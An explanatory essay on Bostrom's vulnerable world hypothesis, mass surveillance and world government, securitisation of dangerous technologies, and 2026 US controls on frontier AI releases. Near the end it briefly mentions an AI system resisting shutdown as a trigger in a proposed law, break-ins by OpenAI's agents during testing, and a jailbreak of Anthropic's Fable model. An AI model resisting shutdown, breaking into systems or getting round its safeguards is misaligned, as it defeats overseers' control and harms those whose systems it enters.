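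Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball if anyone had been able to cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Physicists could not have kept this secret for long, and no government could have removed all the glass and metal from the world. Bostrom thinks people would have abandoned cities, and that even the optimistic outcome would have involved constant police raids and on-the-spot executions.

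The hypothesis has three parts:

1. Technological development continues.
2. At some point it provides capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely under conditions like today's.
3. Those conditions persist.

If all three hold, devastation is very likely. Bostrom defines devastation as at least 15 percent of the world's people dying, about 1.2 billion today, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

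Bostrom calls today's conditions "semi-anarchic", for three reasons. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. And people's motives vary widely. Most actors look after their own interests, but a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

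Bostrom regards it as an open question whether the urn contains a black ball, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't.

In principle, people could escape the danger by changing any of these conditions. Bostrom thinks stopping all technological development is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, though he supports giving up particularly dangerous lines of research. He also doubts that anyone could change human motives enough. That leaves better policing within states and stronger government above them. Which would help depends on what goes wrong.

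| Bostrom's example | What goes wrong | Preventive policing | Global governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | A few people can cause mass destruction | Essential | Essential if some states won't police their citizens |
| Safe first strike | A few powerful states gain by attacking first | Little help, and may make war worse | Essential |
| Worse global warming | Very many people each gain by doing a little harm | Useful only if the harmful acts are hard to see | Essential if some states won't cooperate |
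| Surprising strangelets | A well-meant experiment has an unforeseen disaster | Little help | Useful only once somebody recognises the risk |

In the second example, nuclear weapons are as hard to make as in reality, but whichever side strikes first can destroy all of the other's weapons. Surveillance of citizens would not prevent such a strike, because the danger comes from governments. In the fourth example, a physics experiment turns ordinary matter into an exotic form and destroys the planet. Even a perfectly coordinated world would have run the experiment, so the only protection is to assess the risk better beforehand.

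The argument for a world government is strongest if a single person could kill billions, for example with an engineered virus. Every country would then have to police its citizens almost perfectly. A state might refuse, perhaps because its constitution protected privacy. Bostrom compares such a state to a failed state that shelters terrorists, and he thinks other states could fairly object.

The global authority Bostrom has in mind would have to prevent wars between great powers and control the most dangerous technologies, but it could leave other matters alone. It wouldn't have to be a federation. He says a superpower strong enough to impose a solution on everyone in an emergency would satisfy his hypothesis.

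### The freedom tag

Preventive policing means monitoring people closely enough to stop them before they carry out a catastrophic act. To show how far this could go, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", using deliberately Orwellian names. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software analyses the recordings as they come in and sends anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can speak to the wearer or send a drone or the police. The system blurs intimate body parts and hides identities unless an investigation needs them.

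Bostrom says that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, the world could monitor everyone for less than 1 percent of its output. For 8.2 billion people, that is about $1.15 trillion a year. He thinks the system could pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes. But the $140 figure is a threshold for affordability, not an estimate of the actual cost, and it doesn't account for the system's largest drawback, the loss of freedom.

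He raises the possibility of building such a system in advance without fully using it, because a danger might become clear only hours or days before somebody acted on it. He admits that this risks what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", even if nobody intends to use the system that way.

Bostrom has other serious reservations. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make people afraid to say anything unusual. A world government would be a single point of failure, because if a bad ideology took hold there, the government could prevent anyone from trying alternatives. Bostrom says "almost nothing" about these drawbacks because he considers them well known, and he does not say whether the benefits outweigh them.

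### Whether cheap mass destruction is possible

In Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson objected in 2018 that he had not yet seen data showing that small groups can do more and more damage. He cites the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. Sandberg found that the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons are about equally lethal for their price. Heavier weapons also need large support teams, and he found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

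That is good evidence against a steady rise in danger, but a black ball would be a sudden jump. In 1938 no trend in the power of explosives would have predicted the atomic bomb. Even in 1945 Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, told Truman that the bomb would never go off. Nielsen adds that energy is not what makes nuclear weapons expensive. The electricity equivalent of a kilotonne of explosive power costs around $50,000, and a modern American bomb costs less than that per kilotonne. The hard part is making the plutonium or enriched uranium.

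Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium grains. Its inhabitants would rarely see a fire, because carbon dioxide puts out most fires. But magnesium burns in carbon dioxide, so once they understood enough chemistry, anyone with a spark and a little oxygen might set the whole surface alight. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but the story shows how a civilisation could live with such a danger for centuries without suspecting it.

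Hanson's trend is most likely to appear in biology. In 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that one of its AI models would help amateurs make biological weapons. Nobody has yet killed large numbers of people this way, so the evidence is only about what people might be able to do.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply in the journal that published Bostrom's paper, Ćirković thinks people should look into the urn before drawing. Researchers would map possible technologies and how they depend on each other, then steer away from the dangerous ones. He compares this to a mechanic, who can find the fault in a car without knowing every part. The map would help funders decide what to support. It would also help anyone looking for a black ball, so its makers would have to keep parts of it secret. Ćirković does not discuss this need for secrecy.

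Hanson also objects to basing policy on unlikely disasters. Lawyers say that extreme cases make bad law, and he worries that they make bad policy too. People can imagine extreme cases that would justify more government and others that would justify less, but they have little evidence for comparing them.

### How many people would use it

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass murder and could not be deterred. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to get biological and nuclear weapons. Aum had money and trained scientists but failed to make an effective biological weapon, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed about a dozen people. Groups that want destruction for its own sake are rare and may be less competent than groups with political aims, but this is less reassuring if the technology requires no competence.

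Reducing the number of such people might seem an obvious alternative to watching everybody. Bostrom thinks it would help surprisingly little. Suppose that a new weapon lets one person kill anywhere between a million people and everyone alive, a range of about four powers of ten, and that each power of ten is equally likely. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation then varies over a similar range. Halving the number of willing attackers prevents disaster only if the number needed falls between the old total and the new one, which has a probability of about

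$$\frac{\log_{10} 2}{4} \approx 7.5\%.$$

This agrees with Bostrom's own guess of 5 to 10 percent.

Ćirković objects that the number of willing attackers isn't fixed and that oppression can raise it. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a physicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who watches Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If surveillance drifts towards totalitarianism, it could create more willing attackers. The mechanism is believable, though a novel is weak evidence for it. By Bostrom's arithmetic, halving the number of willing attackers lowers the risk by only about 7.5 percentage points. Doubling it should raise the risk by about as much, so surveillance that caught nearly all of them would still make people safer.

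### What surveillance would miss

If one person in a million would attack, the world has about 8,200 potential attackers. A system that caught 99 percent of them would miss 82. Missing 82 might be tolerable if each could destroy a neighbourhood, but not if each could start a pandemic that killed billions. To have a 90 percent chance of missing nobody, the system could have no more than about a 1 in 78,000 chance of missing each attacker.

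The system would also accuse innocent people. If it wrongly flagged one person in 10,000, that would be 820,000 people, or 100 for every real attacker. Bostrom expects that after several cities had been destroyed, the public would support locking up 100 innocent people for every genuine plotter. He may be right, but a system that depends on that support could hardly start before the first attack.

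The people a world government trusted would be best placed to break its rules. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 were sent by a scientist at an army laboratory working on defences against anthrax. A world government would need similar laboratories, as well as officers who could switch off its surveillance cameras.

Better defences might make some of this surveillance unnecessary. In an online discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, one reader suggested replacing it with vaccines and protective equipment. These defences work without anyone having to identify the attacker. If each person infected with a virus would otherwise infect six others, the outbreak shrinks once masks, clean air and vaccines block more than five-sixths of transmission. Another reader replied that Bostrom claims mass surveillance is necessary only for a weapon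 so powerful that a single use could kill billions. This is a fair reading, but good defences would also reduce the number of weapons that powerful. They would help much less against easy nukes, since no mask or vaccine protects a city from a nuclear explosion.

### Surveillance limited by design

Nielsen asks whether anyone could design what he calls "provably beneficial surveillance", which would leave people at least as free as they are today. It would have to detect and stop catastrophic acts while guaranteeing many kinds of privacy, freedom of action and the ability to pursue most science. He uses "provably" to mean with mathematical proof where possible and with very strong practical safeguards elsewhere.

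He is encouraged by how little harm Apple, Google and America's National Security Agency seem to have done, given how much they know. Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about a typical citizen. He also notes that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight and no real competition, and have rarely split the work among organisations with different motives, so designers have many untried ways to make them safer. But Apple may do so little harm mainly because it can't imprison people and its customers can buy another phone, and neither would be true of a world government.

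Bostrom has a similar idea, which he calls "structured transparency". Several independent bodies would have to agree before anyone could use the system, and each would see only what it needed. Suppose there are five bodies, and that each has a 10 percent chance of falling under the control of people who would abuse it. If they are truly independent, the chance that all five do so is

$$0.1^5 = 0.00001,$$

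or one in 100,000. If a single government appoints all five, the chance may be close to 10 percent. Requiring five approvals also makes failures more common. If each body answers in time 99 percent of the time, all five do so only 95 percent of the time, which is far too unreliable to stop an attack that could kill billions.

So the design works best when the bodies depend on different governments, and a world government would make that hard to arrange. Nielsen hasn't proposed a specific system, and he says we should be extremely hesitant to accept the kind Bostrom describes.

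### Tyranny without an outside

Totalitarian governments have so far been short-lived, and Caplan argues that succession was their weakest point. Stalin and Mao held power until they died, but Khrushchev and Deng then softened their systems, and Gorbachev's reforms ended the Soviet Union. Party officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and many lost faith in their own system. A regime could keep its officials loyal by cutting off foreign contact, but would then fall behind countries that were still learning.

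A totalitarian world government would not have this problem. Its officials would see no better way of life elsewhere, and its economy could stagnate for centuries without making it vulnerable to a rival. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, by the legal scholar Ilya Somin, emphasises that people could no longer "vote with their feet" by moving to another country. Around three million East Germans left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961.

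Technology could remove other causes of collapse. Caplan doubts that better surveillance of the public would make much difference, because twentieth-century regimes already controlled the public well enough. Brain scans that exposed secret doubters within the party would be more dangerous, as would genetic selection for obedience. If medicine could keep a dictator healthy indefinitely, the regime might never face a succession. Bostrom suggests that AI police could suppress any revolt and robots could replace workers. The ruler would then no longer depend on soldiers who might refuse orders.

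Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one. Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin as a democracy, and that the danger is what it becomes later. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson worries that a world government might rot, forbid people from settling other planets, or be very good at pursuing bad values.

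The sociologist James Hughes takes the opposite view in IEET's *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*. He thinks people notice the harm governments do but overlook the harm of having no government, and argues that the average person was better off under Stalin than in stateless Somalia. He is right that anarchy kills people too. But the comparison understates the harm done by Stalin, whose policies caused a famine that killed several million people in the early 1930s, and most countries today are nothing like Somalia.

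A world government also might not be permanent. Empires have broken up through civil wars and quarrels among generals, even without a richer neighbour to set an example, and a world government would have provinces that could rebel. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* describes a perpetual regime as much less likely than a long-lasting one, though the difference might not matter much to the people living under it.

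### How the odds change the answer

In Bostrom and Cirkovic's book, Caplan estimates a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25 percent if only one country remains. He doesn't take these guesses too seriously. In Econlib (2008), he wrote that he had "never lost a night's sleep" over the possibility that crusades against global warming or asteroids would end in totalitarianism.

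They do allow a rough comparison. Let $c$ be the chance of a devastating catastrophe without a world government, and $r$ the share of that risk a world government would remove. Let $t$ be the amount by which it raises the chance of lasting tyranny, and $b$ how bad such a tyranny would be compared with the catastrophe. A world government is then the better choice if

$$rc > bt, \qquad \text{or} \qquad c > \frac{bt}{r}.$$

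Caplan's figures give a $t$ of 24.9 percentage points. The table shows how high the chance of catastrophe must be before a world government is worth the risk.

| Added chance of lasting tyranny | Removes 90% of the risk, tyranny as bad as catastrophe | Removes 50% of the risk, tyranny as bad as catastrophe | Removes 90% of the risk, tyranny twice as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.9 points | 28% | 50% | 55% |
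| 5 points | 5.6% | 10% | 11% |
| 1 point | 1.1% | 2% | 2.2% |

Somebody who expects an easily made plague within a century could accept Caplan's odds and still want a world government, while somebody who shares Hanson's doubts would reject one even if it added only a few percentage points to the risk of tyranny. The choice also depends on how bad tyranny is compared with the catastrophe. A thousand-year tyranny may be worse than losing 15 percent of the population, because civilisation could recover from that loss, but most people would consider extinction worse than the tyranny.

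A 28 percent chance of catastrophe sounds high, but over a thousand years it amounts to an annual risk of only about one in 3,100. Few people who worry about engineered viruses would put the risk lower than that. But the comparison so far assumes that the alternative is to do nothing. If better defences and narrower rules could remove half the risk without a world government, then a world government that removes 90 percent would remove only 40 percentage points more. On Caplan's figures, the chance of catastrophe would then have to exceed 62 percent to justify a world government.

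People could also wait, since a world government would be easier to create later than to abolish. Bostrom answers that international agreements can take decades, as with nuclear disarmament, while a black ball might come with very little warning. He suggests starting with partial measures, such as background checks for people who work in certain laboratories and better tracking of key biological materials. These would restrict freedom only slightly and make an engineered plague less likely, but they could not stop anyone who needed only glass, metal and a battery to make a weapon.

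## When a technology is treated as a security threat

Ordinary politics seldom gives governments the power to monitor laboratories or withdraw a product. They usually get it by persuading people that an issue is a threat to survival, so that measures outside normal politics become acceptable. Scholars of international relations call this securitisation. It can stop dangerous work much faster than a treaty can, but it has also led governments to build dangerous technologies sooner.

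### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), they kept the traditional view that security is about survival, but applied it to politics, society, the economy and the environment as well as military affairs. They studied how people turn an issue into a security matter.

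First, somebody with authority, such as a president, declares that something people value will not survive unless they act. An audience, such as a parliament or the public, then has to accept this, or the attempt fails. If the audience accepts it, the speaker can take measures that the usual rules would forbid, such as secrecy, censorship or war. Stritzel (2007) quotes a later definition by Buzan and Wæver, in which a shared belief in the threat serves "to enable a call for urgent and exceptional measures".

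Securitisation theory applies whether or not the danger is real. Wæver was wary of securitising even real dangers, because talk of security encourages people to think in terms of "us" and "them". That thinking may suit a war, but it can make pollution or poverty harder to deal with.

Some features of AI make it easy to convince people that it is a security threat. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) points out that people are more likely to accept claims about an abstract threat when nothing in their experience contradicts them. Most voters have used a chatbot, but few have seen a military AI system. Security agencies also decide what to classify, so the officials who declare a threat may control the evidence their audience sees.

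Buzan and Wæver later used the term macrosecuritisation for attempts to protect something much larger than a state, such as humanity or the planet. These attempts usually concern possible future disasters, so it matters whether the danger is a threat or a risk, a distinction made by the political scientist Olaf Corry. A threat leads directly to harm, like an enemy's missile aimed at a city, while a risk is a condition that makes harm possible later, like cheap equipment for making DNA. A government can remove a threat and then give up its emergency powers. But a risk rarely disappears completely, and almost anything might contribute to it, so measures against it can spread and have no obvious end.

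### The case for existential security

In *Existential Security* (2020), the Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears argued that governments should make human survival a goal of security policy. He thought national security was a poor guide to dangers that threaten everyone, and could make them worse. A nuclear arsenal, for example, may protect the country that has it while increasing the danger to all countries. Treating extinction as a security problem could also bring in a great deal of money for preventing it. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2024, and very little on preventing engineered pandemics.

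Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, doubt that governments can apply the methods of national security to all of humanity without repeating the worst features of those methods. Somebody has to decide what counts as humanity and what threatens it. Colonial powers claimed to act for civilisation while treating many people as savages outside it. No world body can speak for everyone today, so the most powerful states would probably decide. Hobson and Corry fear that a "global security elite" would then pursue its own interests in humanity's name.

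They also worry that emergency powers would never end, because Sears's framework treats risks as if they were threats. They report that Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made a similar criticism in 2021 of Bostrom's proposal for worldwide surveillance, which would use exceptional measures against the mere conditions that make a catastrophe possible. Those conditions may last as long as technology does.

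These are good objections to giving anyone open-ended powers, but they don't show that humanity has no common interests. A pandemic virus would kill people no matter who defined "humanity". Between 1967 and 1980 the World Health Organization led the eradication of smallpox, with help from the United States and the Soviet Union and without a permanent state of emergency. The objections are much stronger against secret or coercive measures than against vaccines.

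Sears accepted part of the criticism. *Nathan Sears* (Belfield, 2023) quotes him as writing that his work was "guilty of papering-over difference" and that different communities might put different threats first.

### Why great powers fail to unite

In his later doctoral dissertation, Sears asked why states so often fail to take extraordinary action against dangers to everyone. He studied attempts to control atomic energy internationally from 1942 to 1946, the making of the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. He concluded that the outcome depends mainly on whether the great powers agree or compete, according to the abstract in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*.

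Leaders can describe a dangerous technology as a threat to humanity or as something a rival might get first. Sears thought three things influence which description prevails: how stable the balance of power is, how strong the domestic groups promoting each description are, and what leaders believe. Efforts to unite fail when "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

The Baruch Plan fits this well, since neither superpower trusted the other to go first. The Biological Weapons Convention is a more doubtful success because, as Belfield objects, the Soviet Union secretly broke it. The great powers agreed on a text, but Soviet leaders still seem to have feared their rivals more than the weapons themselves. Three cases, one of them unfinished, are also too few to show which of Sears's three influences matters most.

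Another explanation is that leaders never fully believe in the danger. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* examines the atomic talks of the 1940s and the climate talks of 1987 to 1992. It argues that policymakers tend to assume humanity can live with nuclear weapons or climate change indefinitely, because removing either threat would mean changing the system of sovereign states.

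*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears and examines why the atomic bomb has lasted. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened everyone. President Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered international control. By the time most people recognised the danger, governments had organised their defences around the bomb, another example of the Collingridge dilemma, on a much larger scale than the car.

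Nuclear weapons may also make major wars rarer, while making any that do happen far worse. Suppose that deterrence has a 1 percent chance of failing each year. A president who serves four years faces a risk of about 4 percent, and might reasonably call it low. Over a century the risk is

$$1-0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

Each president can leave the problem to the next. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* cites surveys in which many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizeable chance of killing them. Most still didn't name it among their country's biggest problems, apparently because it seemed distant and they could do nothing about it.

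If rivalry is the main obstacle to slowing a dangerous technology, governments need ways to check on one another. But better inspections will achieve little as long as leaders don't believe the danger is real.

### How fear of a German bomb produced an American one

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted by Szilard and the physicist Eugene Wigner, warning President Roosevelt that uranium could make a new kind of bomb. Szilard, who had asked physicists to keep their results secret because he feared Germany, was now asking a government to speed up the research for the same reason. The government started with a grant of $6,000. By the end of the war the Manhattan Project had cost about $2 billion and, at its peak, had employed more than 100,000 people. The project tested a bomb less than seven years after the discovery of fission.

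No company or university would have spent that much on a weapon that might not work. Without the war, somebody would probably still have built a bomb eventually, but it could easily have taken many years longer.

The threat of a German atomic bomb, which had justified the Manhattan Project, disappeared before the project finished, but almost nobody except Joseph Rotblat left. By then the project had money, factories and new enemies. Work at Los Alamos went faster than ever in 1945, and the United States used the bombs on Japan.

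Hatz notes that some policymakers now want a similar national effort for AI. According to Hatz's review, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes from Soviet spying that such a project would have little time to make its system safe, because even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the main ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind. Supporters might hope instead that secrecy would give the project a long enough lead to work on safety.

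### Atomic secrets after the war

Securitisation gave the American government firm control of nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a state monopoly on material for bombs, which kept private companies out of nuclear power until Congress amended the law in 1954. The Act also made whole categories of information "born secret", meaning they were classified as soon as anyone thought of them, even a private citizen with no access to government files.

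Scientists who disagreed with nuclear policy found this system hard to fight. Issues in Science and Technology describes how the Federation of Atomic Scientists lobbied for civilian control of atomic energy, with some early success. The FBI and the House Committee on Un-American Activities then used selective leaks and accusations of communist sympathies against its members. Officials often refused to show the scientists' lawyers relevant evidence, saying disclosure would endanger national security.

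A government that punishes its best-informed critics loses people who might tell it to slow down. In 1948, the House Un-American Activities Committee called the physicist Edward Condon "one of the weakest links" in atomic security, though nobody ever showed that he had been disloyal. Oppenheimer lost his security clearance in 1954, partly because he had opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, and the government did not cancel that decision until 2022, 55 years after his death. Other scientists could see that they too might be punished for criticism.

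Secrecy also failed to keep the bomb in one country. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, with help from spies who had worked inside the Manhattan Project. The 1946 law stopped the United States from sharing its knowledge even with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the first bombs, so Britain started its own programme and tested a bomb in 1952. It still made sense to keep detailed weapon designs secret, because they would have saved time for any later programme. But the rules also restricted ordinary research and political argument.

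### Iraq and false evidence

The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how badly coercive non-proliferation can go when the evidence is wrong. Suspicion was reasonable, given Iraq's earlier secret programme. In September 2002 Condoleezza Rice, President George W. Bush's national security adviser, said that "we don't want the smoking gun to be a mushroom cloud". This securitising move was very effective because it made waiting for proof seem reckless. Congress authorised war the next month.

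The United States and Britain could not persuade most of the UN Security Council to support an invasion of Iraq. UN inspectors had returned to the country in November 2002, and by 7 March 2003 the nuclear team had made 218 inspections at 141 sites. Its leader, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, and said that documents about Iraqi uranium purchases from Niger were fake. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

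After the invasion of Iraq, American investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons. They concluded that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear programme in 1991, though he hoped to restart it once sanctions were gone. The claim that Iraq had mobile germ laboratories had come largely from a defector in Germany, who later admitted lying. Governments had some reason to listen to him, because a defector in 1989 had told the truth about the Soviet germ programme. But inspectors were able to check the Iraqi story, and American officials gave their findings too little weight.

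Suppose that intelligence leaves an even chance that a country has a secret programme, and that inspectors would find a real one 80 percent of the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5} \approx 17\%.$$

Officials who treat a failed search as proof that weapons are well hidden will never learn that there are none. The Iraq War killed well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians. The US government was still citing the 2002 authorisation for the war in 2020, to justify killing an Iranian general in Baghdad, and Congress did not repeal it until December 2025.

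Anyone who wants to use force to uphold a ban on superintelligence faces the same problem. A secret data centre may be as hard to identify as a secret germ laboratory, and a government that believes extinction is imminent will be even less willing to wait for inspectors.

### The United States takes control of AI releases

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking, and the White House began to treat the most advanced AI models as a security matter. In its first attempt at an executive order, officials invited company leaders to a signing ceremony in May, but a few last-minute calls stopped the signing, even though the draft imposed no requirements (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*).

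On 2 June, President Trump signed a revised order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed agencies to develop classified tests of hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could help the government choose those partners. The order said that this part of it did not authorise a mandatory licence.

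Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, a week later. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees, from both models. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* explains that the company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July.

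According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the concern. The company understood that somebody had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the method amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its faults, and that other public models could find the same faults. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt almost all new releases. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the problem, but the government never published evidence that would let outsiders judge.

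The directive was also badly matched to the danger, because an American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal could. Officials seem to have used export law because it let them act the same day. Schneider (2026) says in *Emergency Pod* that a phone call from Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, apparently helped trigger the letter. Private calls may therefore have stopped one government action in May and started another in June.

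Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI limited access to its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is now voluntary in name only, because companies have seen what may happen if they refuse. The think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but notes that the Defense Department had been in a separate legal fight with the company since February. It also warns that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a new model and deny it to the other.

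OpenAI agreed to the administration's request, and no law requires a licence. But a company that needs informal approval has fewer rights than one that needs a formal licence, because it has no published standard to meet and no decision to appeal. The government reportedly finished the framework in early August without publishing it. In November The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release details.

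### Whether the controls slowed anything

The June measures delayed releases by a few weeks and seem to have had little effect on development. Customers lost access to Fable for less than three weeks, and OpenAI waited 12 days between its limited release and the government's approval. Even a regular 30-day wait wouldn't slow the pace of new models, because a company that releases one every three months would still do so, with each model arriving a month later. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up by October. The ban on foreign employees could have slowed research if it had lasted, but it ended with the other controls.

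A month's delay can still be useful if people spend it repairing software that a new model could attack. The June order created a clearinghouse to find software faults and distribute repairs. The order resembles differential technological development in that it gives defenders some time with a model before attackers get it. But the classified tests cover only hacking, so they would not identify a model that was dangerous because it could help somebody make a biological virus or because its developers could not control it.

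The measures also strengthened the idea that AI is a contest between nations. The order aims at "global AI dominance". Critics complained that the export controls kept Canadians from using American models while loopholes let China get the chips those models depend on. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models.

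Companies had used similar language a year earlier to resist regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how they told the government that AI leadership was vital to national security, which makes any rule that might slow them look like help to a rival. Officials can therefore use the same framing to justify either removing rules or imposing sudden controls, depending on whether they are more worried about China or about the latest model. Neither use gives China a reason to slow down. According to Sears, the United States has treated AI as a matter of national security rather than humanity's security, which makes an agreement between the great powers harder to reach.

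Governments that call AI a threat can mean very different things by it. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) finds that China's government treats dangers from AI as challenges to social stability and national development, and responds with broad state control.

### Limits on emergency powers

Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Members of Congress proposed two such laws in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act (Rep. Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026) and the AI Kill Switch Act (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026).

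| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the intelligence director |
| What justifies an order | An imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | An incident that has already happened, such as an AI system resisting shutdown |
| What the order can stop | Development, release or internal use | Running the model or giving users access |
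| Time limit | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, renewable | None |
| Evidence | Written findings, and Congress receives each order | A report to Congress |
| Appeal | A fast hearing in which the government must justify the order, then the courts | A petition within 48 hours, then a federal appeals court |
| Largest fine per day | $10 million | $20 million |

The requirement for written reasons and a hearing would have helped Anthropic much more in June than a time limit, which would have made no difference to controls that lasted only 18 days. A narrow jailbreak would probably not have met the FRONTIER Act's standard of imminent catastrophe. Federal officials could restrict a model on that ground only through the bill's procedure, but they might still use export law by giving a different reason.

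How well a time limit works depends on who can renew the order. If the same official decides every 90 days and has a 90 percent chance of renewing each time, an order lasts an average of

$$\frac{90}{1-0.9} = 900 \text{ days}.$$

If a more sceptical body renews only half the time, the average is 180 days. American national emergencies expire after a year unless the president renews them. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and presidents were still renewing it more than 45 years later.

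The Center for American Progress would let Congress override restrictions on a model. But a president can veto an attempt by Congress to end an emergency, as Trump did in 2019, so a stronger rule would make an order lapse unless Congress approved it. Congress can be slow, though, and might let a necessary order expire through neglect. One compromise would let officials act alone for 45 days and require a court or Congress to approve anything longer.

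Courts can do little if they can't examine the evidence, as the atomic scientists' lawyers discovered. Some evidence has to stay secret, since publishing a method for breaking into power stations would cause the harm the order was meant to prevent. In some security cases, Britain appoints lawyers with clearance to see the secret evidence and challenge it for the accused, although they generally can't discuss it with the accused afterwards. The FRONTIER Act would also create licensed outside assessors with access to the largest developers' unredacted records. An assessor who found an imminent danger would have to report it to the government within 72 hours, so officials would not have to rely on a phone call from a rival company.

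Appeals should not automatically suspend an order, because a dangerous model could do damage before the hearing. The AI Kill Switch Act sensibly keeps an order in force while a company petitions for reconsideration. But the secretary who issued the order also decides the petition, which fails if the secretary doesn't answer within five days. The bill also leaves a gap by excluding incidents during structured testing, so its emergency power would apparently not have covered the break-ins by OpenAI's agents that July.
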